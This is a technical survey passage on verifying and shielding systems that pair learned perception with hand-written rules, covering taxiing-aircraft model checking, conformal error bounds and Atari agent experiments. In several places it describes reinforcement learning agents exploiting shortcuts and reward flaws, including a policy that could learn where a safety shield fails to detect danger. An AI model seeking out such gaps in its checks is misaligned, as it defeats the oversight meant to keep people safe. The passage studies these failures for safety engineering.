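This design's safety guarantee covers perception errors. With a chosen level of confidence in the measured error-rate ranges, the probability of staying safe for *H* steps is at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the perfect-information shield keeps the system safe for one step. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, a correct model of how actions change them, a safe start and true error rates within the measured ranges. Fog that never appeared in the labelled images could push the error rates outside those ranges.

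The bound also falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With β at 0.95 and γ at 1, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. The system did better in simulation, avoiding failure in 66% to 73% of runs. For the bound to reach 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995, but the highest value tested was 0.95.

The taxiing experiments used error rates from a real perception network. Each shield had the setting that gave it the fewest failures:

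| Shield | Left the safe range | Stuck | Completed 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest reading | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Tracks one belief, with fixed error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Tracks a sample of the possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Covers all possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield that covers all possible beliefs gave the best balance, but it still left the safe range in a quarter of runs, which is too often for use at an airport. In a separate comparison using data from the earlier conformal study, it failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, while the conformal shield failed in 12.5% and got stuck in 85.5%.

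On an obstacle course with 50 states and only three possible readings, covering all beliefs instead of tracking a single one reduced failures from 16% to 6% but raised the share of stuck runs from 52% to 80%. On a pole-balancing task where the readings almost identified the state, every shield that was practical to run completed 97% to 99% of runs. The full method was too slow for that task, which has 82 states, and for another with 344.

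### Rules with learned predicates

For all of these shields, someone must define the facts in the rules in a form that perception can supply. That is hard for a rule such as "do not hold a sharp object close to a person". In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) present NEUPRO, which keeps the rules hand-written but learns predicates such as "close to". An existing detector finds the objects, and a small network gives each predicate a degree of truth. NEUPRO combines these degrees much as NUDGE does in its game rules, so it can be trained on labels that show only whether a scene obeys a rule.

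NEUPRO judged safety correctly in 92% of photographs of a real robot in seven kinds of situation, compared with 55% for Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model. NEUPRO can also identify the facts behind a verdict, for example that the robot is holding scissors and that the scissors are close to a person. But it still misjudges about one image in twelve, and labels for whole rules don't ensure that each predicate matches its name.

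Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about an object that the detector misses. If the detector misses the person, the rule about sharp objects does not trigger. The researchers tested NEUPRO only on judging still images, so its effect on a moving robot is unknown.

The method in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* learns its propositions while the policy trains, from a signal that shows whether an action led to a violation. It then takes the most likely combination of facts and removes every action whose written precondition those facts don't satisfy. At the junction, "go" would stay at 0.8 if the probability of red were 49% but drop to zero at 51%. The known constraints among the propositions keep the facts consistent with one another, but consistent facts can still be false, as "green and not red" would be at a red light. The paper reports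 far fewer violations during training in four test domains.

### When the shield and the policy make the same mistake

The main objection to shields is that the shield and the policy may fail together. In the probabilistic logic shield, two networks receive the same image. One proposes an action, and the other supplies the facts used to check it. If low sun makes a red light look green, the first network may propose "go" and the second may classify the light as green, so the shield would allow the action.

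Suppose each network misreads 1% of red lights. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at one red light in 10,000. If low sun causes all the errors and makes both networks misread the same lights, both are wrong at one in 100, and the shield adds no protection. Training could make this worse if the policy gets more reward by going, because it could learn to find the situations in which the shield fails to detect red, much as the delivery vehicle learned to reverse through the junction.

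Separate sensors are the most direct answer if they fail for different reasons. A laser scanner can detect a truck that a camera misses in glare, although heavy fog may impair both. A laser scanner doesn't measure colour, so for a traffic light the shield would need a second camera with a different view or filter, or a radio signal from the light itself. Training the shield's network separately also helps a little. Yang and colleagues did this and kept the network fixed while the policy learned, so the policy couldn't alter the shield's perception, but both networks still depended on the same image.

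**Calibrated uncertainty** keeps the shared camera and tries to make the shield cautious when the camera is unreliable. The conformal and interval shields both use this approach. It works for errors that appear in the labelled data about as often as the vehicle will encounter them. If a new kind of glare produced a confident but wrong "green" reading, neither shield would catch the error.

**Conservative defaults** block an action unless there is evidence that it is safe, even if there is no evidence that it is dangerous. For example, the hand-written check described at the start blocks any move into the junction unless the camera shows green. It stops the vehicle when the camera is blind or faces the wrong way, but still lets the vehicle enter on a false "green".

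### The cost of caution

All three remedies can make the system stop more often. In the task with 344 states, an agent must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, and its readings don't show whether either danger is close. At one setting, the shield that tracks a sample of beliefs had no failures, but the agent got stuck in every run. At a less strict setting, an agent with a simpler shield that used only the latest reading completed about 97% of runs.

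In the experiments, a run ends when it gets stuck and counts as neither a failure nor a success. A real vehicle has to do something next. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, going straight on, stopping or alerting a human operator, but tested none of these. Stopping is probably reasonable for an aircraft on an empty taxiway, but it could cause a crash if a delivery vehicle is halfway across a junction. The designer needs a different fallback there, and choosing between the two fallbacks again depends on correctly perceiving where the vehicle is.

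## What can be proved about the combined system?

A shield checks each action while the vehicle is moving. Engineers also want to know, before the first trip, how likely the whole system is to fail. They can often get an exact answer for the hand-written parts.

An experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways is a good example, because its rules fit on a page. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, reduced the system to a few situations:

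- The aircraft's position is centre (within 1.6 metres of the line), left or right (up to 4.8 metres), or far left or far right (up to 8 metres). Beyond 8 metres, it has left the taxiway.
- Its heading is straight (within about 12 degrees), left or right. Beyond 35 degrees, it has turned too far to manoeuvre easily, which also counts as a failure.

Five positions and three headings make 15 situations. The controller has a rule for each reading, such as "if at the centre and pointing left, turn right", and a second list of rules gives the effect of every move. A person can check all 15 cases by hand. If every reading is correct, the aircraft never fails, and from any situation it is back on the centre line and pointing straight within four moves.

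### Why nobody can write down "sees correctly"

To extend this proof to the camera, an engineer would have to state formally what counts as a correct output from TaxiNet. The statement might begin "for every image that shows the aircraft left of the line, the output is *left*". A proof would then need a definition, in terms of pixels, of which images show this. Such a definition is hard to write, because each image consists of 216,000 numbers and the same position looks different in rain, at dusk or on fresh paint, and an engineer who had one could use it instead of the network.

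Engineers can prove narrower statements about a network, for example that small changes to the pixels of one image won't change the output. But the original output may have been wrong. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) names writing logical specifications for vision networks and modelling the images themselves as the two main obstacles to verifying these systems.

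To avoid reasoning about pixels, engineers usually measure how often the network is wrong in each situation, then use those error rates in place of the camera and network when they verify the rest of the system.

### Fifteen situations and 11,108 images

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in confusion matrices. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
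|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage is the count divided by its row total, and the model uses it as a probability. A second matrix gives the probabilities for position, which TaxiNet got right in 62% of the images.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. TaxiNet reports "centre" with a probability of 0.842 and "pointing left" with a probability of 0.304. The model treats the two as independent, so the probability of both is 0.842 × 0.304 ≈ 0.26. When both occur, the controller turns right unnecessarily. Other misreadings raise the chance of an unnecessary right turn to 27%. The chance of an unnecessary left turn is 12%, and in the remaining 61% of cases the aircraft correctly goes straight.

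A program called a probabilistic model checker repeats this calculation for every situation and every move, and adds up the probability of failure. It never runs the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. One query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

The study also tested a run-time check, a set of rules that flag images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The system takes a new image whenever the check flags one, and gives up after ten flags in a row. The check flagged 18% of the test images, and TaxiNet's accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76% on the rest. Working through the published rules for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight, gives these results after ten moves:

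| | Has left the taxiway | Has turned too far |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| With the check | 4.6% | 4.5% |

With perfect readings, all four numbers would be zero, so the controller's rules are sound and all of the risk in this model comes from perception.

The numbers are only as accurate as the model, which is crude in places. It counts an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line as straight and keeps it in the centre for as long as it goes straight on, but at 5 metres per second a real aircraft would drift sideways by almost 0.9 metres every second. The matrix also gives zero probability to TaxiNet reporting "right" for an aircraft pointing left, because that error never occurred in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be about 0.14%.

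Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed the problem of limited data by calculating confidence intervals for the probability of failure. This was much slower. In two hours they could calculate the intervals for no more than three moves, and even for those they had to leave out the errors that never appeared in the data.

### Bright and dark

Error rates also depend on which images the engineers collected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided TaxiNet's test images by lighting. The network estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, it classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as heading left. For the same position in the dark, it classified 499 images correctly and 621 as heading left, an error that makes the controller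 turn right.

The researchers built a separate model for each kind of lighting and analysed each one over 20 steps, which they call a scenario. For every starting situation, they calculated the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of surviving and ending in each of the 15 situations. Two scenarios then combine by simple arithmetic:

P(failure) = P(failure in the first) + Σ P(survive the first and end in *s*) × P(failure in the second, starting from *s*)

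The sum runs over all situations *s*. The table gives the highest possible probability of failure for an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start centred and straight:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The model that pools all the images overestimates the risk on a bright day by a factor of ten and badly underestimates it in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise taking the exact values "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified, but the difference between bright and dark is still large enough to matter.

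Often nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change, so the researchers look for a condition on the aircraft's starting probabilities that every scenario preserves. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε from any start that meets the condition, and the surviving aircraft meet it again at the end, then the probability of a failure in *k* scenarios, run in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

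For bright scenarios alone, the method works with ε = 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios in a row. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, it uses ε = 30.6%, and the bound for just three scenarios is 67%. The proof is valid, but that bound is too high to justify letting the aircraft taxi. Someone also has to list the kinds of lighting beforehand, and the proof doesn't cover low sun on a wet taxiway unless someone has collected images of it.

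### From one step to a whole journey

Suppose the delivery vehicle takes 100 readings on a journey, and each has a 0.1% chance of being dangerously wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Adding the 100 chances gives 10%. This sum, known as the union bound, is an upper limit whether or not the errors are independent.

Now suppose that all the errors come from a dirty lens, which spoils every reading on one journey in 1,000. Each reading still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but only 0.1% of journeys contain an error, far fewer than the simple calculation predicted.

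Assuming that perception errors are independent is too optimistic when a failure takes several errors in a row. Suppose each reading has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the vehicle runs a red light only after three consecutive misreadings. The probability that any given three readings are all wrong is one in a billion if the errors are independent, but one in 1,000 if a dirty lens makes them occur together.

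The TaxiNet model draws a new, independent error for each image. An aircraft that has just made an unnecessary right turn has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, so the chance of turning too far within two moves is about 1%. If the same shadow on the ground caused the same mistake in both images, that chance could be as high as 27%. The model also treats the run-time check's flags as independent, so the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But if fog triggers the check on one image, it will probably trigger it on the next nine too.

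### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the conformal shield applies to single images, can also handle correlated errors if engineers treat a whole trip as one measurement. Suppose they record 99 test trips, note the largest perception error in each, and use the 95th smallest of these errors, say 0.4 metres, as their bound. If the next trip takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 trips, so it has a 95% chance of staying within the bound. This works for any network and any correlation between errors within a trip.

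The alternative is to bound each step separately and add up the risks, which takes far more data. To be 95% sure about a 90-step trip, each step's bound can fail at most 0.056% of the time. Engineers would need data from at least 1,799 trips to calculate bounds that reliable, compared with as few as 19 for a single bound on the whole trip.

Given the error bound, a program computes every state the system could reach while the error stays within that bound, and checks that none of those states is unsafe. If the bound is too loose, this set of states becomes so large that the proof fails. A single bound for all locations has to cover the places where the network's error is largest, even if the vehicle spends most of its time elsewhere.

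Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, vary the bound with the system's state. They divide the possible states into regions and record each trip's largest error within each region. With *M* regions and an overall risk of 5%, each region's bound may fail in at most 5%/*M* of trips, so by the union bound, at least one fails in no more than 5% of trips. A search algorithm sets the borders between regions to make the bounds tightest where the system spends most of its time, especially early in the trip, because early errors have longer to grow.

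They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the researchers blurred the images to make this harder. They simulated 4,000 trips, half for calculating bounds and half for testing. With a single bound, the largest set of reachable states at any step had a size of 0.94, which is almost useless on a track 1.8 units long. An existing method that varies the bound over time reduced the size to 0.225, and using seven regions reduced it to 0.115.

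The advantage was smaller in a follow-up study by Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. With more trips used for tuning, the time-based method's figure fell to 0.177. The seven regions still gave about 0.115, but the calculation took more than 250 hours instead of 48. The study also simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car driving round a corner using a laser scanner. Using regions, the researchers showed with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 centimetres using the time-based method.

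A 95% guarantee allows one trip in 20 to break the error bounds. A trip that breaks them won't necessarily end in a crash, but the proof no longer covers it. For a 99.9% guarantee with seven equal regions, each region's bound would need at least 6,999 trips.

The guarantee also assumes that the engineers recorded the trips with the same controller, because a different one would take the car to different places. An engineer who edits a steering rule therefore has to record new trips. TaxiNet's error rates are calculated per situation rather than per trip, so an engineer could change the controller and reuse them. But this requires the stronger assumption that errors depend only on the aircraft's position and heading.

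### Keeping the network in the proof

Another option is to keep the real network and replace only the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a second network to generate the image a camera would produce, given the vehicle's state and conditions such as lighting. The verifier then calculates bounds on the actions that the perception and control networks could output for any image this generator can produce.

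In their main test, a car must brake for a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres away, at speeds of up to 30 metres per second. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With an older generator of 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 38% of the cells undecided. In about 31% of the starting states, the car couldn't stop in time even with full braking from the first moment, so most of the crashes were unavoidable.

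The proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For colour images, with the researchers' own generator, 18% of the cells were still undecided after 550 hours.

Simpler networks are also easier to verify. In ten hours, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with a small perception network and only ten with a larger one of a different type, although the larger network judged distances more than twice as accurately. A developer who required a proof might therefore choose a less accurate perception network for the car.

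The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. In effect, the proof replaces a statement about pixels, which nobody could write, with an assumption about the generator.

### Testing the assumptions somewhere new

All of these guarantees need test data that resemble the conditions of use. Peper and colleagues propose a way to check this when a system moves to a new environment. In the original environment, engineers calculate a range for each error rate, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour for any error rates within those ranges. The engineers then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the error rates there fall within the original ranges. The result combines both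 probabilities, as in "with 90% confidence, the system has at least a 95% probability of behaving safely here".

Suppose the delivery vehicle's proof holds if the vehicle misreads between 1% and 4% of red lights. In a new city, it misreads 3 out of 100. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is only a 56% chance that the true rate lies between 1% and 4%, so a hundred red lights are too few to show that the proof holds in the new city.

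A real system operates in many situations, and some will have little data, so Peper and colleagues suggest summarising the confidence values for all situations by their median. The median can be high even if the error rates have changed completely in a few situations, and the vehicle could fail in those. The lowest value is the cautious choice, but it may be close to zero just because one situation is rare.

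More data cannot correct a wrong specification. Peper and colleagues give an example of a safety requirement in which a car must stop within five seconds of observing a pedestrian in its way. A car that never detects pedestrians satisfies this rule. The formal version uses the proposition "pedestrian", and the proof protects people only if that means a pedestrian is really there, whether or not the network detects one. Even then, the rule allows the car to take five seconds to stop for someone it will reach in two.

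## How do failures change when a part is learned instead of written by hand?

An engineer who can't prove that a learned part is safe might consider writing it by hand instead. The best evidence about how this would change failures comes from experiments that replace one part, keep the task the same and compare how the versions fail. Most of these experiments use Atari games, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles and robots.

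### Pixels, masks and lists

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained game-playing agents with one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and changed only what the agents received as input:

- **Pixels:** the last four frames in greyscale.
- **Object masks:** frames with everything outside the objects' boxes blacked out.
- **Binary masks:** white boxes where the objects are, on black.
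- **Object list:** the objects' positions, sizes and similar properties as numbers.

The masks are a compromise between pixels and symbols. A fixed procedure decides what to delete, and the network learns what to make of the rest. The researchers call this approach OCCAM. They trained every agent on the original games, then tested it on altered versions without further training. These are average scores from three trained agents per input, leaving out the best and worst quarter of games:

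| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Boxing, boxers in new colours | −2 | 77 | 96 | 100 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 3,934 |
| River Raid, new colours | 392 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 3,583 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 3,063 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
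| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent sometimes stands still | −4 | 20 | 11 | −21 |

New colours ruined the pixel agents' performance but hardly affected agents that received binary masks or lists. The clearest benefit of specifying the input by hand is that an agent can't depend on colours it never receives.

The agents with masks or lists could still fail when the game worked differently. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. With all the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, it only has to walk, but these agents never got it across. They had perfect information about where the cars were, but had apparently learned to time their steps by the usual traffic.

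In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks. The masks treat the banks as background and remove them, yet the masked agents did as well as the pixel agents on the normal river. Blüml and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. When they straightened the river, the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while the pixel agents lost only 15%. The hand-specified filter had removed information the agents needed, but the scores on the normal river didn't show this.

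### Did masking cure the Pong shortcut?

The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues examined followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When that paddle sometimes stood still, the agent with the most explicit symbols did worst, losing 21 to 0, while the agent with object masks still won easily. All the masked agents scored a perfect 21 when the opponent was invisible.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut doesn't require a fully symbolic representation. They suggest that an image network gives more weight to objects that are close together, as the ball and the agent's paddle are when they touch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent had the same kind of network and still learned the shortcut.

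The masks also didn't fix the problem reliably. With binary masks, the 95% confidence interval for the score ran from −2 to 20, so some of the agents probably still followed the paddle. When the researchers made the game sometimes repeat the agent's last action, the score with object masks fell from 20 to 12. The training algorithm mattered too. An agent trained on plain pixels with a different algorithm, C51, scored 18 in the test where PPO scored −4, but only 1 when the game sometimes repeated actions.

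An object list therefore makes this shortcut easier to find and repair, but not less likely to arise.

### People and simplified games

A low score on an altered game might only mean that the alteration made the game harder. To rule this out, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes a study in which 128 people each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and an altered version. Their scores rose on 13 games, but fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on MsPacman, where the maze changed.

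Human players went from 18 crossings to 36 in Freeway when the cars stopped, and from 460 points to 2,431 in Kangaroo with the monkeys and coconuts disabled. A pixel-trained agent that scored 13,525 in the ordinary Kangaroo game scored 0 in this easier version, presumably because it had earned its points by punching monkeys, as other Kangaroo agents did.

Agents with object input coped with colour changes, but their scores fell sharply on most gameplay changes. The SCoBots, whose decision trees people can read, held up best of the object-based agents, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. That is still a poor result for games that people found easier, and better perception wouldn't have improved it. The failure in Kangaroo probably came from the reward, and the one in Freeway from training without any stationary cars.

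### Letting the reward adjust perception

Those experiments took object positions from the game's memory. When a network has to find the objects, the designer must decide whether to freeze it before the policy starts learning or keep training it on the task's reward. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two choices in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, using a system called INSIGHT.

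INSIGHT learns in three stages:

1. Existing vision models find and track the objects in about 10,000 frames of play. A small network learns from these frames to predict which objects are present, how big they are and where they are.
2. A neural policy learns to play by reinforcement, using the small network's internal numbers as input.
3. At the same time, a set of short equations learns to imitate the neural policy, using only the predicted coordinates. The equations are the final policy.

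During stages 2 and 3, training minimises

total loss = policy loss + imitation loss + 0.001 × complexity of the equations + 2 × error on the labelled frames

Freezing the perception network lowered the game score in all five games for which Luo and colleagues present the comparison in detail. The table shows the average error in the objects' coordinates, as a percentage of the screen's width or height:

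| Game | All objects, frozen | All objects, adjusted | Objects the equations use, frozen | Objects the equations use, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

The reward made the network more accurate about the objects that the policy used, and slightly less accurate overall in three of the five games. This is sensible for playing a game, but less so if an engineer later wants to reuse the symbols, because a new rule may depend on an object that didn't affect the old reward. Some of the improvement may also not be real, because the two versions learn different equations and the adjusted one may have picked objects that are easier to locate.

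The adjustment can also change what the symbols mean. The imitation loss depends on the predicted coordinates as well as on the equations, so training can reduce it by moving the coordinates. For example, if placing the ball slightly too high makes the equations match the neural policy better, training balances that improvement against the error on the labelled frames. The last term in the loss limits this drift, but only for situations like those in the 10,000 frames. Without that term, reasoning shortcuts would be much more likely.

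A policy can score well even when its symbols are inaccurate. On Freeway, INSIGHT averaged 32.7 crossings, more than the human score of 29.6, with coordinates that were off by 15% of the screen. An error of that size in the vertical direction would put a car in the wrong lane. An equation containing "height of the third car" may therefore depend on a number only loosely related to any car's height.

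Overall, INSIGHT matched or beat a purely neural agent with the same architecture on nine Atari games. In a driving simulator, it completed 63% of its trips, compared with 49% for the neural agent, with an uncertainty of about 11 points on each. INSIGHT still learned the Pong shortcut while scoring 20.9 out of 21. Its equation for staying still gave the opponent's paddle a noticeable weight and the ball's coordinates very small ones. GPT-4, which INSIGHT uses to explain its policies in plain language, described this dependence correctly but got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong. Luo and colleagues suspect that jitter in the predicted coordinates caused the mistake, in which case a perception error also corrupted the explanation.

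### Mixing rules with a network

The action selector can combine both kinds of part. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, ran a set of logic rules and a neural network side by side. The rules use an object list, and the network uses pixels. Each gives a probability for every action, and a third component, the blender, decides how much each one counts:

π(*a*) = β × π_neural(*a*) + (1 − β) × π_logic(*a*)

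The blender recalculates β at every step. In Kangaroo, it has rules of its own, such as "use the network if a monkey is close" and "use the logic if nothing is around". A language model wrote both sets of rules, and training adjusted their weights. These are the scores, where 100 is human performance:

| Game | Network (PPO) | Network (DQN) | Rules only (NUDGE) | Rules and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
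| Kangaroo | 26 | 98 | 112 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | 61 | −4 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

The two pure designs failed in almost opposite ways. In Seaquest, the submarine must also surface for air. The PPO network aimed well but didn't plan ahead. Because surfacing without a diver loses points, it learned to stay underwater and shoot sharks until its oxygen ran out. The rules were better suited to collecting divers and surfacing, but worked poorly against enemies, which require quick, precise movements. NUDGE did fairly well in Kangaroo, which has fewer enemies, though it was worse at punching monkeys and dodging coconuts.

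The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the network. NUDGE searches for its own rules, so it differed from the mixed agent in its rules as well as in lacking a network. How badly a network performs also depends on how it was trained, as the two neural columns show.

Shindo and colleagues report that the mixed agent is robust to changes in the game. With the enemies or barrels removed, it averaged 187 points in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong. PPO scored zero in all three, which is easy to beat. With enemies present, the agent's Kangaroo score was 474% of human performance, or about 14,000 points by the usual reference scores. If both tables count points in the same way, the agent lost almost its entire score when the enemies were removed. People averaged 2,431 points in a similar version. The rules may have kept the agent climbing, but it made little progress.

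The researchers also tried a learned blender, a network that sets β from the pixels, but it did worse than the hand-written one in Kangaroo and Seaquest. Even with a hand-written blender, training could in principle switch off one side, so they added a term that rewards keeping β away from 0 and 1.

### Rules that choose among neural skills

BlendRL still needs a rule for every basic movement that the logic controls. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, which instead puts the rules in an upper level that picks a skill, such as "go to the surface" or "shoot enemies". A neural network trained for that skill then picks the movements. A language model writes a separate reward for each skill from the game's manual. All the skills learn from the same play, including moves that another skill chose.

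There are three versions of the upper level:

- In the **neural** version, a network estimates the future reward from each skill and picks the highest.
- In the **symbolic** version, written rules pick the skill. No two rules can apply at once, so an engineer can always trace the choice to a single rule.
- In the **mixed** version, written rules decide which skills are allowed, and a network picks the best of those.

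Suppose the submarine is low on oxygen and a shark is close. The symbolic version needs a fixed priority, and if surfacing always comes first, the submarine may rise into the shark. The mixed version allows both surfacing and shooting, and picks the one with the higher learned value. If the values are 5 for surfacing, 7 for shooting and 9 for collecting divers, it shoots, because the rules block collecting divers at such a moment, however high its learned value. But it can still keep shooting until the oxygen runs out, as the PPO network did.

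The comparison agents mostly learned the one skill that earned the most points, which was shooting enemies in Seaquest and dealing with threats in Kangaroo. The NEXUS agents, including the version with a fully neural upper level, learned more of the intended skills, such as climbing and collecting fruit in Kangaroo. One of the comparison agents also had two levels, but it had no separate rewards for the skills. The written rewards therefore seem to have prevented the one-sided behaviour more than the readable rules did.

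Emunds and colleagues also report that NEXUS scores competitively with purely neural methods, exploits flaws in the game's reward less and performs better on simplified games. They gave every agent a perfect list of objects. The rules explain why the submarine surfaces but not how it steers on the way up, so a collision during the ascent would be as hard to explain as any other neural failure.

### Turning an agent's runs into a program

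The experiments so far add hand-written structure to a learned player. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large model that already operates a desktop computer well, but plans every click afresh, even for a task it has done many times. The method turns one of the model's runs into a program, which replaces most of its decisions with code. Ordinary code fixes the order of steps, the loops and the conditions. The program calls a model only when it needs to read the screen, either to find a button from its description or to check a condition such as "the slide is solid blue".

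The first version of the program often fails, so the method repairs it:

1. The program runs several times from a fresh start. One model describes what changed on the screen after each step, without knowing the task or the code. A second model uses these descriptions to find the first step that went wrong, and a third inspects the resulting files.
2. If a run fails, the original agent takes over from the point of failure and tries to finish the task.
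3. A coding model rewrites the program, using the diagnosis and whatever the agent did that worked.

In one task, the user wanted a blue background on every slide in a presentation. The first program pressed the "select all" shortcut and chose blue, but only the first slide changed. The diagnosis was that the shortcut had no visible effect. The repaired program edited the background of every slide directly in the file, reloaded the presentation if the menu offered that option, and checked that the slide was blue. It worked in all three test runs.

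The researchers ran each task three times, using two sets of desktop tasks and two models. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all three runs:

| Tasks and model | Agent, average run | Agent, all three runs | Program, average run | Program, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific software, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 26.0 |
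| Scientific software, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7 | 29.6 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| Everyday software, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| Everyday software, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 72.0 |

On everyday software, the program was slightly less likely than the GPT agent to succeed in a single run but more likely to succeed every time. Judging by the third row, the agent's result varied between runs on at least 32% of the tasks, while the program's varied on no more than 10%. Moving control flow into code replaced occasional failures on many tasks with consistent failures on fewer of them.

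Permanent failures are easier to find because one test run usually reveals them. They are also worse if nobody tests, since a faulty expense program will make the same mistake in every report. The models that judge programs in this method may approve a bad one, which then runs unchanged until someone notices.

With Claude, programs built from several runs of the agent but never repaired succeeded in all three test runs on 9.5% of the scientific tasks, compared with 42.6% after repair. Programs can contain values copied from the agent's run, such as a particular date. To expose these, the researchers repaired some programs on variants of a task, with different details or a different starting screen, and then tested them on the original. The share of tasks on which these programs succeeded in all three test runs was 8.6 to 17.5 percentage points higher than for programs from an existing automation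 method.

On everyday software with Claude, each run of the program cost about one cent and took 103 seconds, while each run of the agent cost about $2.10 and took almost six minutes. Across the four settings, the savings covered the one-time cost of building the program after 3 to 27 runs.

To handle situations that the program doesn't cover, the system makes a last check before any step that changes something. A model uses the screen contents to estimate the probability that the step should not run now. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the step and can pass the task to the agent or a person. Like the shields described earlier, this check depends on correct perception.

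### The punch that no rule mentions

In all these designs, a person or a model must choose which facts the symbols can express. Shindo and colleagues tested what happens when that choice is incomplete. They asked the language model to write rules for the Kangaroo agent without telling it that a kangaroo can punch monkeys.

A selector that uses only the resulting rules has no basis for choosing to punch. Better perception won't help, because even if the monkey is detected perfectly, no rule connects it with punching. More training won't help either, because it only changes the weights of existing rules. This kind of failure is at least predictable, since a person who reads the rules can see that punching is missing if they know that punching is possible.

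In the mixed agent, the network can respond to things the rules' vocabulary leaves out, because it receives the raw pixels and can learn to punch by trial and error. Suppose a monkey is close and the network's weight β is 0.8. The rules give "up" a probability of 1, while the network gives "punch" 0.9 and "up" 0.1. The agent then punches with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If β were 0.2, this would fall to 0.18.

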